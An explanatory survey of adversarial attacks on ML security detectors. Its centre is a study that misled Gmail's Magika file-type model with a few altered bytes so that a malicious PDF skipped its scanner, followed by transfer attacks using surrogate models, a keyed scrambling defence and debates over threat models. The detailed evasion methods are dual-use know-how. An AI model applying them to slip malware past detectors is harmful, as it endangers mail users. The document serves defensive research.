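*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the system that scans Gmail attachments for malware. Unlike OBELISK, which was an experimental pipeline, this system was in daily use. The researchers worked at Google, several had helped build the file-type model they attacked, and the Gmail team gave permission. The model's weights were public, so the attack was white-box. Google then replaced the model with a private one that depends on a secret key.

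### How misrouting defeats a scanner

Gmail first checks attachments for obvious malware using fast signatures. It then identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner built for that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs. These scanners are too slow and use too much computing power to run on every file.

Magika is a small neural network that identifies file types (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024). It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, then assigns the file to one of 113 types. Older tools mostly use handwritten signatures, and one of them recognised a line of JavaScript only after someone removed the spaces around an equals sign. Magika sent several million Microsoft Office files a day to specialised scanners that would not otherwise have examined them.

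Magika identifies file types and does not itself detect malware. But if it labels a malicious PDF as a Windows program, Gmail may send the file to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs. The PDF scanner might have recognised the malware, but it never receives the file. For the whole system this is an exploratory integrity attack, even though the attacker has not had to disguise anything from the PDF scanner. The attack works with any wrong label, as long as the scanner for that file type misses the malware.

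Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that attackers could use the public model to find small changes to a file that mislead it, and that making the model resistant would take significant work. Gmail adopted the model anyway, alongside older tools, because it was more accurate on many important file types.

### The white-box attack

Anyone could download Magika's weights. Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail used the same version, so they sent several files through Gmail and found that its model behaved much like the public one. The production model did have exactly the same parameters, so an attacker needed neither a surrogate model nor queries.

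He had this complete knowledge only of Magika. Gmail's other file-type checks and its specialised scanners were still secret, so for the system as a whole he was closer to the gray-box attackers who knew one part of OBELISK.

The attack uses the gradient to find the bytes that most affect the label, tries other values for them, keeps the best change and repeats. Nasr and colleagues adapted it from an attack on language models, whose inputs are also discrete symbols.

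The test used 1,130 files, ten of each type. At first, the altered files did not have to keep working. Changing 5 bytes made Magika misidentify the file type in 90% of cases. Those 5 bytes are a tiny part of a file of several megabytes, but 0.3% of what Magika reads.

Many such changes would break a real file. A PDF, for instance, must begin with certain characters. So Nasr and colleagues repeated the attack on seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, and changed only parts that don't affect how the file works, such as comments. This time they needed 13 bytes to reach 90%. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded.

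These figures count wrong file types, not malware that reached an inbox. The 1,130 files came from Magika's test set, and its designers had left out any VirusTotal file that an antivirus product flagged, so most of the 1,130 were presumably harmless. Nasr and colleagues also point out that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of effort, because nobody looks at these bytes and an attacker may lose nothing by changing 1,000 instead of 10. They use the number mainly to compare defences.

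To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, altered it, and sent it through Gmail to another of their own accounts. Gmail delivered it. The file also had to fool the older file-type tools and lack its usual extension, because otherwise Gmail appeared to send it to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's result. Some computers would fail to open a file without an extension, which makes the attack less useful in practice. The test shows that the attack was possible, but one file is too few to tell how often it would have worked. Google has since changed the production model, and Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still works against it.

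### Private weights and many surrogates

The obvious remedy was to stop using the public weights. To test defences, Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not have the production model, but still had Magika's design and training code and could collect similar files. They gathered 20 million files to train the attacker's surrogate models.

The simplest defence is to retrain the same network from a different random starting point and keep the result private. Ten-byte changes prepared on one surrogate then worked against the private model only 35% of the time, whereas the white-box attack succeeded on nearly every file.

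But the attacker can train many surrogates and look for changes that mislead all of them:

maximise (1/N) Σ ℓ(y, fᵢ(x)), with at most k bytes changed

f₁ to f_N are the surrogates, y is the file's true type and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, which the attacker now wants to be high. Averaging helps because each surrogate makes different mistakes. For example, the toy spammer's surrogate wrongly ranked "thanks" above "invoice" as a sign of good mail. He could train a second surrogate on someone else's mail.

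| | Weight of "invoice" | Weight of "thanks" |
|---|---|---|
| First surrogate | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Second surrogate | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Average | −0.85 | −0.6 |
| Real filter | −1.1 | −0.4 |

The average ranks the two words correctly, although its weights are still wrong. Against Magika, the success rate approached that of the white-box attack as the number of surrogates grew. An attacker therefore needs more computing time when the weights are private, but can still succeed. Also changing the private model's architecture made a single surrogate less useful, though an attacker could partly compensate by training surrogates with varied architectures.

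### Hidden preprocessing and adversarial training

Google could also hide which bytes the private model reads. Nasr and colleagues moved the three segments by up to a few hundred bytes and kept the positions secret. Changes prepared on one surrogate then succeeded far less often. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen positions still succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker who could also send test files and see their labels could narrow down the real positions, and so needed less computing power.

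Adversarial training, which trains the model on altered files as well as ordinary ones, worked against changes of the size used in training, but attacks that changed more bytes succeeded nearly every time. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% when the training examples had up to 10 altered bytes, and to below 90% with 15. Google's scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week, so a drop of two percentage points could mean billions more mislabelled files. Nasr and colleagues did not pursue this defence further.

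### One round of AES

The defence Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes before the model reads them. It borrows from AES, a standard cipher that encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. With a 128-bit key, AES has ten rounds. Each full round replaces every byte using a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with part of the key (Bouillaguet, Derbez and colleagues, *Low Data Complexity Attacks on AES*).

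Gmail's defence divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks and applies one round of scrambling to each, using the same secret key. The private model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. It can do this because identical blocks always produce the same scrambled output. For example, PDFs that start with the same block still share a first block after scrambling.

An attacker who trains a surrogate with his own key gets differently scrambled bytes, so a change that works under his key will probably have a different effect under Google's. More rounds would spread each change further, since one altered byte affects four bytes of its block after one round and all 16 after two. But they would also make it harder for the model to detect that two files are similar, and accuracy dropped significantly as Nasr and colleagues added rounds.

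They tested the defence against an attacker with 512 surrogates, each trained with its own key and random starting point. The attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Some of these successes may not be due to the surrogates, because changing many bytes at random also makes the model misclassify files. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

Researchers had tried secret keys before, mostly with images. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed putting a keyed transformation in front of a classifier, and *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) reported that one such defence withstood attackers who trained substitute models with their own keys. But according to *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), carefully designed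 attacks can bypass an earlier key-based defence. The 20% for Gmail's model likewise comes from testing one kind of attack, and a stronger attack may exist.

### What a key can hide from an attacker with queries

Nasr and colleagues compare the secrets in their defence to those in ordinary computer security, such as encryption keys. The comparison holds in one respect, since the attacker may know the whole method and Google has to hide only the key and the weights.

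A good cipher also protects its key from someone who has seen many inputs together with their encrypted outputs, but one round of AES does not. Bouillaguet and colleagues showed that two such pairs are enough to recover the key with about 4,000 trial encryptions, which is almost no work for a computer. Gmail's attacker can't do this because Google hides the scrambled bytes, so the key's safety has little to do with the strength of the cipher. If the key leaked, an attacker could train surrogates with the correct scrambling, and the defence would presumably be about as weak as private retraining.

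The larger difference is that the attacker doesn't need the key. He needs only one working file that the model mislabels, and he can look for it by trial and error. A useful file-type model has to treat similar files alike, so its output for one file is a clue to its output for a similar one. AES is designed to remove such clues. Google could not use the full cipher because the model would have had nothing to learn from.

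Queries had already revealed the hidden byte positions, and they can also reveal Anagram's secret random choices. A 128-bit key has too many possible values to guess, but a query attack can use the model's answers directly, without finding the key. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough search would defeat their defence. They say attacking the model directly succeeds more often than a transfer attack, but they don't say how much more often. The 20% figure therefore does not apply to an attacker who can query the model.

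An outsider can send attachments to his own Gmail account, but he sees only what Gmail does with them. If Gmail blocks one, he can't be sure which stage was responsible. Still, a few files were enough for Nasr and colleagues to confirm which model Gmail was using.

Queries can also get an attacker caught. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) points out that a security system may slow down or suspend an account that keeps sending items the system recognises as harmful. Existing attacks that rely on labels send many such items. The paper's own attacks sent 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer, but in some cases needed many more queries overall. Limits on suspicious accounts therefore give Gmail protection that the secret key cannot.

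A leaked key also takes longer to replace than an ordinary encryption key, because the model has to be trained on the new scrambling. Training the original Magika took almost seven days on one graphics card.

### Whether to publish a security model

Google's release of Magika gave attackers the exact model that Gmail used. Publishing a merely similar model can help them too. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied companies that run a large image classifier on their servers and put a smaller version on customers' phones. An attacker with the small version needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the large one. They measure the harm done by publication as

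P(attack succeeds with the published model) − P(attack succeeds without it)

A company that wants to publish a model only has to keep this difference small, which is easier than making the private model resist every attack. Hong and colleagues suggest training the published model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. Nasr and colleagues tried this with Magika and found that it hindered an attacker who had only the published model, but became much less effective when the attacker trained more surrogates in the same way.

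The paper concludes that, with its keyed defence in place, having the public version of Magika gives an attacker no advantage. The results make this plausible but don't establish it, because every attacker in the transfer tests had Magika's design and training code. The tests didn't measure the success rate of an attacker without them, so there is nothing to compare with.

Publication also has benefits. Fratantonio and colleagues hoped it would lead to wider use and improvements, and outsiders soon sent more than 100 problem reports and proposed changes. Nasr and colleagues add that it lets researchers study a real system and develop better defences. Their study is only modest evidence for this, because people inside Google could have tested a private model just as well. But an outside researcher could have run most of the white-box tests with the public release alone.

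The secret key protects Gmail but not other users of Magika. Google's *Magika* project page lists VirusTotal and abuse.ch, a service that tracks malware, among its users, and *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) cites a version for Apache Tika, a widely used toolkit for analysing documents. Anyone who relies on the public weights still faces a white-box attacker, although a wrong label does little harm if it only affects how a file is displayed or indexed. Nasr and colleagues released the code for their defence, but not for the attack. Other organisations can therefore train a private version if they have enough files.

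Google released Magika 1.0 in November 2025, a month after the study. It recognises more than 200 file types, so the study's exact byte counts may not apply to it. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) covers speed, accuracy and new file types but does not mention resistance to attack. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Gmail's keyed model.

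## Which level of knowledge a security test should assume

The 20% success rate against Gmail's keyed model applies to an attacker who prepares everything on surrogates. The model's designers concede that an attacker who could query it would do better. A test result therefore depends heavily on which attacker the tester assumes. Some researchers want tests to assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector, while others prefer one who resembles the criminals that security companies deal with.

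### The case for the worst case

Barreno and colleagues preferred to overestimate the attacker and noted that this is common practice in computer security research. Overestimating attackers leads a company to spend too much on defence, but a company that underestimates them may discover its mistake through a break-in.

Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of everything except the key. A cipher's design is hard to keep secret because many people work with it, and it is slow to replace, whereas a key is short and easy to change. Attackers can get hold of detectors' internals too. Google published Magika's weights, and antivirus companies often install their signatures on customers' computers.

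Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender assumes that the attacker knows the system's design, which for a detector means the features and the learning algorithm. This does not by itself justify a white-box test, because the trained weights could count as the key, and an attacker who lacks only the weights is gray-box. However, weights make a poor key because an attacker can approximate them with surrogate models, and the owner has to retrain the detector to change them.

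Tests with well-informed attackers have also exposed many defences that did not work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), researchers circumvented seven of nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. These defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model much harder to fool. Similarly, if the toy filter hid its scores, the spammer could no longer watch his score fall as he added words, but "meeting" and "invoice" would still get his message through.

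Vassilev and colleagues list further cases in NIST's 2025 taxonomy. Carlini and Wagner bypassed 10 methods for detecting altered inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defences with attacks designed for each one. Most of this work concerned images, but PDFrate had the same problem. Retraining it stopped the attack its designers expected but not the mimicry attack.

Vassilev and colleagues add that cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for widely used learning algorithms. Evidence that a detector is secure therefore comes mostly from tests, and a weak test can miss the detector's vulnerabilities.

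### The case for realistic attackers

In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have lost touch with what attackers do. Several members of the team work in industry, including at Meta and Norton. They analysed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 89% tested only neural networks and 63% focused on images. Only three papers gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own labour.

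Apruzzese and colleagues first object that most studies attack a model, while real attackers face a whole system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that mix learned and other methods. The first layers are meant to block attacks that rely on volume, such as query attacks, and the final decision draws on several layers and takes time. They call a system "invisible" if ordinary users cannot tell whether, when or why it reacted to them. An attacker learns little from querying such a system.

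They also argue that, because any attacker can succeed with enough resources, a defence only has to make success too expensive. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, who said in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious mark in common, rather than optimising an adversarial example. He also asked why his company should prioritise this threat when more common attacks already get past detectors. On this view, a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers is still valuable, because most attackers are poorly informed.

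In intrusion detection, Ennaji and colleagues go further, calling white-box attacks "unrealistic in practice" because outsiders cannot access the internals of a deployed detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that these systems are not designed for outsiders to query. It considers simple, blind changes to traffic the most practical attacks, and concludes that most defences against gradient attacks are burdensome and achieve little on networks.

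This description is reasonable for a private detector on a company's own network, but less convincing for one that an attacker can download or buy, since he can study his own copy for as long as he likes. As Wagner and Soto argued, an intruder may also be able to learn about one machine's detector from another machine with the same software.

The lack of recorded gradient attacks is weak evidence too. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. But an intruder who evades a detector sets off no alarm, and even if someone discovers the intrusion later, the traffic may not show how the intruder designed the attack. In the slides for their 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their thesis.

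Gradient tests can be useful even if no attacker ever computes a gradient, because the weakness is there either way. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the best ones. The gradient makes this search faster.

### What real phishing pages show

The best evidence about real attackers comes from a commercial detector of phishing websites, which uses several models to analyse a page's appearance and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation.

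That is about 2%, but the figure is unreliable. The slides give a total of about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022, not 4,600. According to the slides, most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data, and the team then looked closely at a small subset of the rest. The 100 pages may therefore be a sample rather than a full count.

A larger problem is that the analysts may not see the most successful attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that blocks a page if it closely resembles a known brand's site without being that site, passes it as benign if the resemblance is low, and sends only the cases in between to analysts. An attacker who knew the detector well would push his page's score well below the threshold, as Biggio and colleagues recommended, so the analysts would never see it. If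 the detector in the first study worked the same way, its uncertain pages would mostly come from attackers who had only partly succeeded.

An attacker who uses simple methods may still know a lot about the detector. If blurring a logo is enough, a phisher with a full copy of the detector has no reason to do anything harder. The finished page also doesn't show how the phisher found the trick. Skylight's bypass of Cylance came from detailed study of the product, but someone who saw only the modified files could easily have concluded that they came from guesswork. Defenders can therefore use the phishing pages to decide which tricks to fix first, but can learn much less from them about what attackers know.

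Some evidence suggests that crude evasion methods make phishing pages easier for people to recognise. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) showed screenshots to 470 people, half of whom saw ordinary phishing pages and half adversarial ones. People recognised real adversarial pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Of four kinds of alteration made by the researchers, only added typos were more noticeable than ordinary phishing. A phisher who knew which changes affected the detector could choose the ones people overlook, and would probably deceive more victims.

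Participants in one study knew it was about phishing, which probably made them more careful than usual. Draganovic and colleagues did not tell their 126 participants the topic. Most of the adversarial pages from the company were poorly made, but some of the better ones deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts.

Low-effort attacks work better against some detectors than others. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tested 12 evasion attacks on phishing detectors and found that realistic, low-effort ones reduced performance by 3 to 10%, though some detectors were immune to the most realistic attacks. A buyer who tested only those attacks would not learn how well the immune detectors withstand a more determined attacker.

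### Black-box tests can be unrealistic too

A study can hide the model from the attacker and still give him unrealistic advantages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) classifies 164 attacks on image classifiers by four assumptions: whether the attacker can send queries, how detailed the answers are, how much data he starts with, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data.

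The most studied attackers could not send queries but had data, or a ready-made model, that closely matched the target's training data. Suya and colleagues found no attacks designed for someone with plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's, although they think this may be the most relevant case in practice. Security studies make similar assumptions. For example, Tang and Li trained their surrogate on the same Enron emails as the target. The assumption can matter a great deal. In the digit test by Suciu and colleagues, the attack was far less successful when the attacker lacked even 30% of the training data.

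Suya and colleagues also found that attacks do not always make good use of extra information. They allowed up to 100,000 queries and compared attacks that use the model's confidence in its top label with one that uses only the label. The label-only attack mostly outperformed the others, including a new one that the researchers had adapted for this setting. A detector that withstands a score-based attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a label-only one. These results come from images, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for malware or spam.

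Query budgets are another weak point. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It finds such attacks less effective against real cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in earlier tests. Some black-box attacks do need few queries, however. GAMMA got most malware past a decision-tree model with only 30 queries per file.

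The number of queries is also an incomplete measure of cost. Debenedetti and colleagues instead propose

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries and c₀ is the basic cost of each. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the detector labels harmful, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flagged query, for example because the provider may suspend the account. Suppose c₀ is 1, and one attack needs 1,000 queries, with 500 flagged, while another needs 10,000, with 100 flagged.

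| Extra cost of a flagged query | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 51,000 | 20,000 |

The first attack looks ten times better if a study counts only total queries, but it is the worse choice once the extra cost of a flagged query is more than 22.5 times the basic cost of a query. Debenedetti and colleagues tested existing attacks on an image classifier and found that at least half of each attack's queries were flagged. One common attack made 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. They could make attacks stealthier, but one stealthier version cut flagged queries by less than half and needed at least 350 times as many ordinary ones.

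*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such stealthy attacks treat ordinary queries as free, and offers a method that minimises the total cost for any ratio of the two costs. A tester still has to estimate that ratio. Both costs are close to zero for an attacker with his own copy of the detector, because there is no account to suspend.

### AI agents and the price of knowledge

An attacker who starts out black-box can become gray-box by using queries to learn about the system. Many systems process an item before the model sees it, and an attacker who doesn't know how wastes many queries. In *Preprocessors Matter!*, Sitawarin and colleagues worked out this preprocessing with a few hundred queries. Their attacks then worked as well as attacks on the model alone.

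Skill can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, which suggests that taking more time can also reduce the number of queries, though two teams are weak evidence.

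AI agents could reduce both the skill and the time an attack requires. Language models have already replaced a trained surrogate in Lan and Nait-Abdesselam's Android study and improved phishing emails by trial and error in *AgentPhishing*. These studies show that models can do some of an attacker's work, but they do not compare this with the effort a human expert would need for the same work, so they do not establish how much skill or time an attacker saves.

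The effect of agents probably depends on where the detector runs. Taking apart an installed product mostly requires skilled labour, and agents can do it without the defender seeing. If that labour becomes cheap, the attackers who have only black-box knowledge of such a product will mainly be those who haven't studied it yet. Probing a detector on a company's server still produces flagged queries, and the provider can suspend an agent's account as easily as a person's. Agents might need fewer queries, but the provider still controls how many they can make.

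Berlin's economic argument also looks weaker than it did in 2022. He thought the costly part of an attack was building a tool that produces varied attacks, but AI agents now do that kind of software engineering much more cheaply. The phishing pages date from 2022 too, so they are poor evidence of what attackers can afford today.

### Matching the attacker to the claim

If a developer claims that a defence works, the test should include an attacker who knows the defence and designs an attack to defeat it. So many defences have failed this test that no one should skip it. Data on current criminal attacks cannot replace it, because criminals have had no reason to attack a defence that nobody uses yet.

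The rest of the attacker's assumed knowledge should depend on where each component runs. A white-box test is realistic for anything installed on customers' computers. For a model on a private server, it is better to start by assuming an attacker who knows the features and algorithm, trains surrogate models on their own data and can send a limited number of queries. The tester should state the query limit and count flagged queries separately.

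A security test can give the attacker full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and still limit what he can do, for example by requiring him to send working traffic. Barreno and colleagues overestimated what the attacker knows, but they also pointed out that routers may alter his packets or change their timing on the way. Much of what looks unrealistic in white-box studies of network traffic comes from researchers editing rows of features directly.

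A white-box test is also more useful if it measures the attacker's effort, as Biggio and Roli recommend. Many detectors fail nearly every time against an attacker with full knowledge and no limit on his changes, so they can't be ranked by the attack's success rate alone. They can often be ranked by the number of changes he needs to evade them, as Drebin and its hardened version were.

Apruzzese and colleagues are right that a company deciding which weakness to fix first should look at the attacks it actually receives. It should not look only at the items its detector was uncertain about, because a well-informed attacker's work would be among those the detector confidently classified as harmless. Analysts could also check a random sample of these.
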